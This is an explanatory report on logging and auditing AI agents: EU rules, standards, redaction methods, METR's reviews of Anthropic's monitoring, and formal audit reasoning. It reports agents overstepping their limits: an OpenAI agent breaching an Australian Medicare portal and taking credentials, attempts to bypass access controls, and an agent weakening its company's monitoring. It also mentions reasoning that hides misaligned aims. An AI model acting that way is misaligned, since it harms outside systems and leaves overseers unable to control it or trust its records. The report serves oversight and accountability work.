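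An AI system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The amending regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Automation, convenience and efficiency do not count as such purposes. Software that stops an infusion pump before it delivers a dangerous dose would probably be a safety component, but an agent that reorders the pump's supplies would not.

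### Why the duties start in 2027 and 2028

The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than a month before then, the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed them. The EU said this was mainly because the technical standards, guidance and national enforcement authorities were not ready on time. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu now lists two starting dates, and machinery has a separate arrangement.

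| System | Example | Start of the logging duties |
|---|---|---|
| A use listed in Annex III | The recruitment agent | 2 December 2027 |
| A safety component of an Annex I product | Software that stops an infusion pump | 2 August 2028 |
| A safety component of machinery | Software that stops a factory robot when someone comes near | 2 August 2028, through the EU's machinery rules |
| Neither | The document agent | No logging duty |

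The European Commission has to add some of the AI Act's requirements to the separate rules for machinery. These include Articles 12, 13 and 19, but not Article 26. A robot's manufacturer would therefore have to keep the logs it controls, while the factory using the robot might have no equivalent duty.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a type and model before the starting date can also keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The provider of a recruitment agent that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore sell it to the law firm in 2029 with no legal duty to make it log anything. The exception may end sooner for agents than for lifts or medical scanners, because providers update agents so often. But the regulation does not specify whether a new underlying model or an additional tool is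 a significant change, so providers and authorities are likely to disagree about when the exception ends.

### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 lists the contents of a log for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. The required items have rough equivalents for the recruitment agent:

| Article 12 requires, for remote biometric identification | Rough equivalent for the recruitment agent |
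|---|---|
| The start and end of each use | The start and end of each screening run |
| The database that the system searched | The applications and selection criteria it used |
| The input that led to a match | The passages that led to a rejection |
| The people who verified the result | The recruiter who confirmed the rejection |

None of the items in the right-hand column is an explicit requirement. For every high-risk system except biometric ones, the provider has to work out which events are relevant to the three purposes and how much traceability is "appropriate". One provider might record every tool call with its arguments and results, while another records only each applicant's name and score. If the agent emailed a rejection to the wrong person, only the first provider's log would show it.

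Some of this vagueness is sensible, because the same article has to cover recruitment software, exam marking and medical devices, and a fixed list of fields would suit few of them. The vague wording also lets an authority decide that a log with very little detail does not achieve the three purposes. Until an authority or a court rules on this, a provider cannot be sure that its log is sufficient, and an auditor cannot assume that a lawful log will be useful.

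The omissions about trustworthiness are harder to defend, because the missing requirements would apply to almost any system. Article 12 does not require hash chains, signatures or any other way of detecting changes to entries, nor does it require a second record outside the operator's control. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, which could give the logs some protection, but it does not deal with an administrator at the law firm who edits an entry. The IETF draft on agents' identity and permissions, which has no legal force, is stricter than the Act here because it asks for tamper-evident logs.

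The duty to record events also does not include a duty to disclose them, so an applicant who wanted to see the recruitment agent's log would have to rely on other rights, such as those in data protection law.

### Draft standards

Technical standards are the most likely source of the missing detail. Once the EU publishes a reference to a finished European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to show that its system meets those requirements.

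The most important draft standard for the AI Act is prEN 18229-1, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It covers logging, transparency and human oversight, which correspond to Articles 12 to 14 of the Act. Because it is a draft, it creates no presumption of conformity. In practice, its final wording could affect whether the recruitment agent's log has to include the arguments of each tool call.

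An international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is at the final draft stage, the last vote before publication. It describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, and an information model, which is a shared way of organising the data. It is meant for use with a risk management system, so an organisation would first identify what could go wrong and then decide what to log. A common information model would help auditors combine agents' logs, which still have no agreed format. But the standard covers AI systems in general, and its published summary does not mention agents or tool calls.

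In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on documenting AI (AI 300-1), but it leaves the documentation of whole systems to future work. This is a serious omission for agents, because an agent's abilities depend on its tools, permissions and harness as well as its model. Two firms could build agents on the same model, with identical model documentation, even if one firm's agent had access to a calculator and the other's had access to a company bank account.

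### The Singapore Consensus

The fullest description of what an agent's log should contain comes from a non-binding document. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, presents the conclusions of a conference on AI safety research that Singapore hosted in May. It describes itself as scientific and "not a policy document". More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, the third of which is auditability.

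The companion report defines auditability as the principle that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. It divides the work between different organisations:

- Developers of agents should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. The logs should also include traces of the agent's reasoning, such as plans it rejected, and users should have a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
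- Deployers should configure the logs for their own circumstances, protect them, make tampering evident and set up alerts.
- Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their audit trails consistent.

For the document agent, this would mean recording the 4 March email's recipient, attachment and result, along with any earlier attempt the agent abandoned. Alvarez would also have a readable history. The companion report cites OpenAI's proposal for an "action ledger", which would let users check an agent's actions without approving each one. Article 12 contains no comparable provision for users.

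The request for reasoning traces is more doubtful. The Agent Flight Recorder leaves reasoning out, partly for privacy. Google's guidance includes intermediate reasoning only where feasible and warns that attackers can target logs. A list of rejected plans might help explain why the agent chose the wrong recipient, but it would still be the model's own account of its choice.

Bengio and colleagues also conclude that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. They cite Article 12, the OECD's AI principles, a Chinese framework on AI safety and Chinese security recommendations for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Article 12 requires automatic logs but not tamper-evident ones, and it asks for traceability that is "appropriate" rather than complete. Most of the four documents recommend good practice.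 Article 12 is the only one that is EU law, and a company could comply with it without keeping logs that are tamper-evident or complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions.

Another gap is that the principle leaves tamper-evidence to the deployer, which may be the organisation with the most to hide after an incident. If the law firm ran the hash chain and held the signing key, it could rewrite the log and still satisfy the guidance, because the guidance on auditability does not require a checkpoint or a record that someone else holds.

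### Outside auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

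The accord set no deadlines, but the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

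Under ISAE 3000, accountants check the criteria they will use before accepting a job, but these companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The companies will also write those standards themselves, so an auditor could find that a company had met its own standards even if those standards were poor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and could benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the question is fair. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some influence over how thorough the audit is. Financial auditing has the same weakness, but financial auditors follow public standards and a regulator supervises them.

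The dated commitments also do not mention records of tool use. An auditor monitoring model safety might ask for the logs of a company's internal agents, and would probably need them to investigate an incident like the one in which an OpenAI agent weakened the company's monitoring. The auditor's contract will determine whether it gets them. The accord places no duties on organisations that only use agents, so it would not affect the law firm's records.

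### Australia's proposals

In October 2026, an Australian federal parliamentary committee on AI sent the prime minister early advice that recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Parliament had set up the committee in August. In September, the public learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a web portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

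On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of AI and cyber risks. They include considering deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. They do not create a duty to report, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* found no reporting rule or start date in them. The government has also proposed an AI safety regulator, as iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports.

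The parliamentary committee published its final report later that month, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the committee supports the regulator, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, payment for creators whose work trains AI models, and earlier consultation with employees about AI at work. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* adds that the committee wants conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. None of the recommendations is law, and neither article mentions a duty to log agents' tool calls.

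A reporting duty would still push companies to keep better logs, because a company cannot report what its agent did if it doesn't know. It would also cover some cases that the EU's logging duties miss. The AI Act generally does not apply to research and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model reached the internet when it should not, which suggests that the Medicare breach happened during development. An Australian rule covering any agent that broke into an outside system would apply whether or not the agent was for sale or its intended purpose was on a list.

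## Who should see the full record, and what should be withheld?

A full record of the email the document agent sent on 4 March would be one of the law firm's most sensitive files. To explain why the agent chose that recipient and attachment, the record would have to include Alvarez's request, the papers the agent read in the matter folder and the text of the email. Some of that material is confidential legal advice, and much of it may concern people who never used the agent, such as a witness whose medical history appears in a statement.

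Tool results carry the most risk because nobody decides in advance what they will contain. An agent that opens a settings file to find out why a program failed may also retrieve a password. The harness then copies it into the log, where anyone with access can read it. The log may also contain trade secrets, such as the instructions a company wrote for its agent or the prices the agent used in a quotation.

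Approval entries reveal how employees behave. Suppose they show Alvarez approved 40 emails in one afternoon and spent about two seconds on each. An auditor would want to know this, because Alvarez may not have read the emails before approving them. But the same entries would let a manager time every approval Alvarez makes.

Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how organisations collect, keep and redact evidence, not as a component of auditability. An auditor cannot check a rule that depends on a missing field, even if the organisation had a good reason to leave it out.

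### Keeping records and deleting them

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what the firm can put in its record. Under data minimisation, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep data that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a fixed period, so the firm has to choose one and be able to justify it.

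This still leaves room for logging. The GDPR allows organisations to keep data that another law requires them to keep, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, and data they need for legal claims. The document agent is not high-risk, so the firm would have to rely on its own need to investigate mistakes and defend itself. That is a good reason to keep the recipient's address and the attachment's hash for several years, but a weaker one for keeping every page the agent read while looking for the right file. However, nobody knows on 4 March which page will matter in a dispute the following year.

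Data protection law can also give people access to parts of the record. A person can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and ask who has received that data. The organisation would have to answer without infringing other people's rights, which is difficult when one log entry contains several people's information.

A copyright case showed that a court can override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and later argued that OpenAI was deleting chats that might show ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Until then, OpenAI had normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise,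 or business customers whose agreements with OpenAI ruled out storing their data.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. In October 2025 the court ended the general duty to preserve new chats, effective 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved. Wang then ordered it to give the other side's lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, but Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

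The newspaper had a fair argument, because only OpenAI held the evidence. And although the court first ordered OpenAI to keep every chat indefinitely, it ended up with a sample without names. But the users whose chats OpenAI preserved were not parties to the case, and most had no say in it. An agent's log could expose users further, since it may contain whole files and other people's messages. The law firm should assume that an opponent in court may one day ask for whatever it logs, though an order to preserve records cannot bring back those it has already deleted.

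### Five ways to share less

An organisation can limit what it reveals without giving up the record. Each method leaves some questions about the firm's emails unanswered.

| Method | A question it still answers | A question it no longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction of the client's name and the email's text | Did a person approve the email before it went out? | Did the email tell the recipient more than it should have? |
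| Hashes in place of content | Was the delivered file the one that Alvarez approved? | What was in the file? |
| Separate keys, with two people needed to open an entry | Where did this email go, once both people agree to open its entry? | Which other emails went to the wrong address, if their entries stay closed? |
| Staged access, with the full record for an auditor and a summary for the public | Did someone outside the firm examine the evidence, and what did they conclude? | Would another expert reach the same conclusion? |
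| A log held only by the user | What did the agent do with this user's files? | Did the same fault affect other users? |

Redaction can interfere with a hash chain. If the firm blanks out the client's name, the auditor's software will compute a different hash for the entry and report tampering. The firm can avoid this by hashing each field separately and then hashing the results together:

entry hash = H(H(recipient), H(attachment), H(time))

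To hide the recipient, the firm gives the auditor H(recipient) instead of the address. The auditor can still compute the entry's hash and confirm that nobody has changed the other fields.

A plain hash does little to hide information that someone can guess. If the firm has 5,000 contacts, an outsider with the contact list could hash every address in well under a second and see which one matches. The firm should add a long random number, r, and store H(r, recipient). An outsider who doesn't know r can't test guesses, but an auditor who receives r and the address can check them against the stored hash. Somebody also has to keep the original, because once the firm has deleted every copy of the attachment, nobody can tell from its hash, 9f2c…, what the agent sent.

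With separate keys, the firm encrypts the content of each entry and leaves only basic facts readable, such as the time and the tool's name. It might require keys from both the partner in charge of the case and an outside auditor, so that neither could read an entry alone. Encryption also lets the firm delete content from a log that nobody is supposed to change. If the hash chain covers the encrypted text, the firm can destroy the key for one client's entries and the chain will still pass its checks. Nobody could then read those entries unless someone had kept a copy of the key.

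A log on the user's computer protects the user's privacy best. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer can in principle see everything that goes into an agent but may choose not to store it, to protect users' privacy. A tool's provider sees only what concerns its own service. The user may therefore have the only complete copy. As with PunkGo's log, the other side in a dispute would have little reason to trust that copy without outside checkpoints.

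The firm can combine these methods. For example, it might keep addresses readable for its auditor, encrypt the text of emails and publish only the auditor's conclusions. Very few people would then need to read the whole record, most of them only after something had gone wrong.

### METR and Anthropic's withheld examples

Leading AI companies already use staged access when outsiders assess their safety. In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and other materials, and METR also reviewed the redactions planned for the public version.

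Redactions can affect how strong a company's monitoring appears. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of AI, including tests of the monitoring and its limitations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

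They still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the right conclusion by giving the monitoring too much credit. That reader would then expect the risk to stay low even if the next model was more capable.

Anthropic held the underlying records throughout. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal report, so they could not check whether its examples were typical. Readers learned in October that the withheld examples mattered, but could not examine them. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

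In November METR had much wider access, but its readers saw less of the important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

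Redaction can also change a reader's impression without making any sentence false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the two versions of the August report say about research speed. The public version says that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gives a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the private version also calls a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A reader of the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to two.

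METR deals with this partly through a redaction summary, which tells readers whether a company removed anything and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its summary says that no further redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. An auditor of the law firm could make a similar statement about entries that clients cannot see. Clients still couldn't check the auditor's judgement, but they would know how much they were relying on it.

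### The breach of the Medicare portal

The Australian government had much less access to the evidence than METR, even though the agent had entered the government's own systems. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures and gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia. By OpenAI's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

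| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing earlier training and evaluation | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia read the email | OpenAI and Services Australia |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency | The Directorate as well |
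| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | The same organisations |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | The public |

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) and most other accounts date it to 18 June.

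The email arrived 84 days after the breach. OpenAI had evidence of what its agent had done but didn't notice it for roughly eight weeks, and then knew about the breach for nearly four more weeks before the government did. A deadline for reporting incidents would shorten only the second delay. OpenAI needed better monitoring to shorten the first. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also discovered its agents' July breach of Hugging Face late because of poor monitoring and alarms, which OpenAI says it has since improved.

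Services Australia probably had evidence too, in its server's logs. The government did not detect the breach before OpenAI reported it, and Albanese said an inquiry would look into why. After the warning, Services Australia took 12 days to ask OpenAI for details. According to ABC News, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing with OpenAI that week.

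As of early October, neither side had released the agent's logs, and important facts remained in dispute. Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". But The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived versions of the portal and found that the site's own code sent visitors' queries to a service that required no login. It also suggested that the files the agent wrote might have been charts the portal created automatically. The Record published its article before OpenAI said the agent had run commands and retrieved credentials, so the article does not address those claims.

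A log with full arguments and results would show whether the server refused any requests, what the agent tried next and what it wrote. The server's logs would provide an independent check on OpenAI's account. The agent's log might also contain working credentials and a description of the weakness the agent exploited, which was a good reason not to publish it immediately. But Services Australia needed the entries about its own portal to repair it, so that was not a reason to withhold them from the agency. OpenAI did tell the government about the weakness.

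OpenAI says it had intended to give the agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologises for both the access and its response. A short early notice giving the time, system and suspected actions would have let Services Australia preserve its logs and close the portal while OpenAI kept investigating.

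The same review found activity at three other Australian agencies. OpenAI told Victoria's health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. It said the activity at the Institute had not met its thresholds for disclosure, because the access seemed consistent with what the public could reach. The post gives no other detail about those thresholds. The agents had also tried and failed to bypass the Institute's access controls. An organisation might well want to know about a failed attempt, since the next one might succeed.

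In September OpenAI said it was introducing a system for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation or evade oversight, according to ABC News. Such disclosures are much better than none, because the public might otherwise never hear of some cases. But OpenAI sets its own thresholds for disclosure, so outsiders cannot use the number of published cases to estimate how often its agents misbehave. An auditor would also need to see the cases that OpenAI investigated and chose not to publish to make that estimate.

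### Competition, safety and hidden reasoning

Anthropic described its November redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is commercial, but it can also be a safety argument, since many people who worry about AI want its development to slow down. It is more convincing for withholding research methods than for withholding examples of failed monitoring, although those examples could teach an attacker how to avoid the monitor.

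Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An auditor's conclusion about this risk is therefore partly an opinion, and other experts need to see the evidence so they can challenge it.

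Cotra's argument is strong for judgements, such as whether a company's monitoring is good enough, but weaker for factual questions, such as where the document agent sent an email. One competent auditor can answer the email question by checking the gateway's log in private, and publishing the client's file would add nothing. Companies therefore have a better case for keeping individual logs confidential than for withholding the evidence behind a general claim that their agents are safe.

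Developers also withhold the text that a model writes while working through a problem. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of this text. It cited the user's experience, its competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. OpenAI argued that such monitoring works only if the company does not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered reasoning. The software developer Simon Willison objected that hiding how a model had handled a prompt was a step backwards for people who build on it.

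An auditor can establish which tools an agent called and what they did without reading its reasoning. The reasoning is more useful for deciding whether the agent knew it was working around a refusal, though the model may not describe its reasons accurately. In March METR recommended deeper investigation of reasoning that conceals a model's misaligned aims. A summary is poor evidence here because it may leave out the relevant passage. OpenAI's reasons justify hiding the original text from users and competitors, but an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could read it without making it public.

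## What makes a record adequate?

The law firm cannot decide what to redact or delete until it knows what an auditor needs. Researchers have studied this for three purposes, and a record that is adequate for one can be useless for another. Nian and colleagues set a general standard for any agent's record. Zhao and colleagues work out which records would settle a particular claim, such as "a person approves every external email". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to explain an accident.

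### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues begin with the verdict an auditor hopes to reach. A full verdict covers what action was taken, in what circumstances, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible and how well the evidence is protected. The record must meet a different requirement for each part.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
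| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields in those entries |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? | Share of the run's phases in the record; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of the firm's rules that the auditor can decide |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions that the auditor can trace all the way back to whoever started them |
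| Evidence integrity | Can anyone have altered the evidence? | Four levels, from no protection to signatures |

Suppose the document agent sends ten external emails in a day and its log has entries for nine. To reconstruct an email, an auditor needs five fields: the recipient, the attachment's hash, the grant number, the time and the result. The log has every field except the recipient. The firm has four rules for the agent, and only the approval rule depends on the recipient. The scores are:

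- action coverage = 9 recorded emails ÷ 10 sent = 0.9
- record fidelity = 4 fields present ÷ 5 needed, averaged over the nine entries = 0.8
- policy decidability = 3 decidable rules ÷ 4 rules = 0.75

The auditor cannot tell from this log whether the agent followed the approval rule, even though these scores look respectable. That rule is probably the one the firm's clients care about most. If the log had omitted the result instead of the recipient, the auditor could tell, but fidelity would still be 0.8 because it is an average over fields.

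The tenth email causes a different problem. Suppose another rule forbids sending emails after 8 p.m. A program could check the nine entries, find no violations and return "comply", even if the agent sent the tenth email at midnight. The coverage score would show the gap, but calculating it requires the number of emails actually sent, which has to come from the mail gateway.

The lifecycle measures are also incomplete on their own. If a record covers nine of a run's ten phases, the coverage is 0.9 whether the missing phase was a single retry or 1,000 steps of unsupervised work. Nian and colleagues therefore also measure the length of the gap.

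The paper calls a run auditable if seven of these scores meet thresholds that suit the deployment, but it acknowledges that it has no method for choosing the thresholds. This is a large gap. Even a coverage threshold of 0.99 would allow the agent to leave out 100 of 10,000 emails, and a firm that sets its own thresholds can set them low enough to pass.

The standard is more useful as a checklist. Nian and colleagues turn it into an "Auditability Card", with one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. In their sample card for Aegis, their own tool gateway, they acknowledge that it has no built-in way to recover missing logs. Such answers would help a firm choose between products. However, the evidence for the standard comes largely from the researchers' own tools, and they have not yet fully audited any system.

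### Starting from a claim

A checklist applies to every agent, but Zhao and colleagues ask what is needed to check a single claim about one agent. They call a claim auditable if someone specifies four things before looking at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four.

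The firm publicly states that "a person approves every external email". To make this auditable, Zhao and colleagues rewrite it as a claim that every email in a defined group met a policy called P-7.

| Element | The firm's claim about March |
|---|---|
| Policy | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends the email, a signed-in person must approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash |
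| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log; the authorization server's log of grants; the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | One proven violation contradicts the claim; support requires evidence that the records include every such email and that each one complied; anything else is undecidable |

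Unlike the public statement, the rewritten claim leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once. It is also stricter in one respect, because a click in the chat window doesn't count as approval. A verdict on the rewritten claim therefore may not hold for what the firm told its clients. The firm could exploit this by choosing a policy that its agent is sure to meet, so an auditor should publish the rewritten claim alongside the verdict.

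Zhao and colleagues treat five other common claims the same way. For example, the claim "The deployed agent is the one we documented" requires records that identify the model, the tools' specifications, and controls such as the approval step, and all of these must match the documented versions.

### The March emails

The worked example shows how the verdict depends on the available evidence. It has five states, which Zhao and colleagues label A to E.

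| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: configuration only | The tool list and the approval settings | Claim undecidable |
| B: email tx-19, 4 March | All three logs agree on the email, and the server has a grant that Alvarez approved | Email complied |
| C: email tx-23, 6 March | A confirmation in the chat window and a delivery to a press address, but no grant in a complete server log | Email violated P-7, so the claim is contradicted |
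| D: email tx-31 | No grant number in the agent's log, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Email undecidable |
| E: an extra email | The agent's signed log has three emails, but the gateway has four from the agent's account | Extra email undecidable |

In state A, the auditor can establish that the agent was able to email any address, but not what it sent. In state B, the auditor can account for one email, but that isn't enough to support the claim about March. For that, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

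Email tx-23 is enough to contradict the claim. The gateway's log records the delivery, the agent's own log records that the agent sent it, and the server's log contains no grant for it. The absence of a grant counts as evidence only if the server's log is complete for the period when someone could have approved one. Otherwise, a grant might have existed and its entry might have been lost.

That is what may have happened to tx-31. The firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage, so the auditor can't tell whether the grant ever existed. The lost hour might also have contained the missing grant for tx-23, if it came before the agent sent that email at 15:40 on 6 March. The grant's absence from the log would then no longer contradict the claim. An auditor should establish when each gap occurred before relying on the absence of an entry.

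In state E, the agent's log passes its signature and hash chain checks, but the gateway has an email that is missing from the log. The agent might have sent it by a route that the harness doesn't log, the harness might have dropped the entry, or a person might have used the agent's account. The firm could avoid this uncertainty by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method on a real agent. They suggest a test in which researchers plant known violations, delete some of the records and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

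### Why the agent's own log is never enough

State E is an instance of a general result. Zhao and colleagues prove that a log written only by the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, can never support a claim that every action complied. The argument compares two possible versions of March:

1. In the first version, the agent sends emails a and b, each with a valid grant, and logs both. The claim is true.
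2. In the second version, the agent also sends email c without a grant, and leaves it out of the log. The claim is false.
3. The log is identical in both versions. Its signatures, hash chain and outside checkpoints are also identical, because they cover only the entries for a and b.
4. An auditor who reads only this log must therefore reach the same verdict in both versions.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. An auditor who must never be wrong can only answer "undecidable".

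The same reasoning applies to any clean-looking log, however long, because the month could always have included one more unlogged violation. It fails for a gateway's log if every email has to pass through the gateway, because email c would then appear in the log.

Similarly, if only the agent's side recorded that Alvarez approved an email, the log could be the same even if Alvarez had approved nothing. The approval, along with the recipient and file it covered, has to appear in a record that the agent's team does not write.

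Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. An auditor can sometimes contradict a claim with one email and a complete log of grants, without a full set of deliveries.

### How far the assumptions hold

The proof uses a simplified model in which the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues showed that false entries are possible too. The agent's log is still inadequate without this assumption, because false entries only add ways for it to be misleading. However, some contradictions become weaker evidence. If the agent's log could contain invented emails, an auditor would need the gateway or another source to confirm that the agent sent tx-23.

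The model also assumes that the agent's team can leave an action out of the record, which may not be true of every log on the team's own computers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by who could have changed it without detection.

| Grade | Type of record | What could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent changes it |
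| 1 | An ordinary log under the provider's control | The operator or provider rewrites it |
| 2 | A signed log with checkpoints that an outsider witnesses | The provider makes a false entry from the start |
| 3 | A log made by a program in protected hardware, which proves which program was running | Someone breaks the hardware's protection |

If the firm routed every email through a grade 3 program that logs whatever it sends, the agent's team couldn't keep an email out of the log, even if they owned the computer. The log would then be independent in the sense that matters for the proof. But if emails could also be sent another way, even a grade 3 log showing three emails would be no evidence that a fourth wasn't sent.

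Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same point with measurements from a company that verifies public web pages. The company's software stopped reading any page at 8,388,608 bytes. It had to exclude 82 addresses whose pages it might have read only in part, and 74 of these had returned exactly that number of bytes. A signed hash of such a page would be evidence only about its first eight megabytes. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. For the mail gateway, the omissions would include any hours when it was out of service.

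The least secure assumption is the writer's independence. Zhao and colleagues count the mail gateway as independent because another team at the firm runs it. That is reasonable if the firm's partners want to check on the agent's team. But if a client is suing the firm, the audited party is the whole firm, which controls the agent, the authorization server and the gateway. The proof then applies to all three logs together. The client would need evidence from outside the firm, such as records from the recipient's mail server or a checkpoint that an outside auditor held.

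A small organisation may not be able to make validation completely independent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that anyone who calls a result "verified" should name the validator, give the source of the evidence and say how separate the validator was from the agent. If the validator and the agent share anything, that person should also state the shared assumptions and the remaining risk. The firm could say, for instance, that its verdict assumes its IT staff did not alter the gateway's log.

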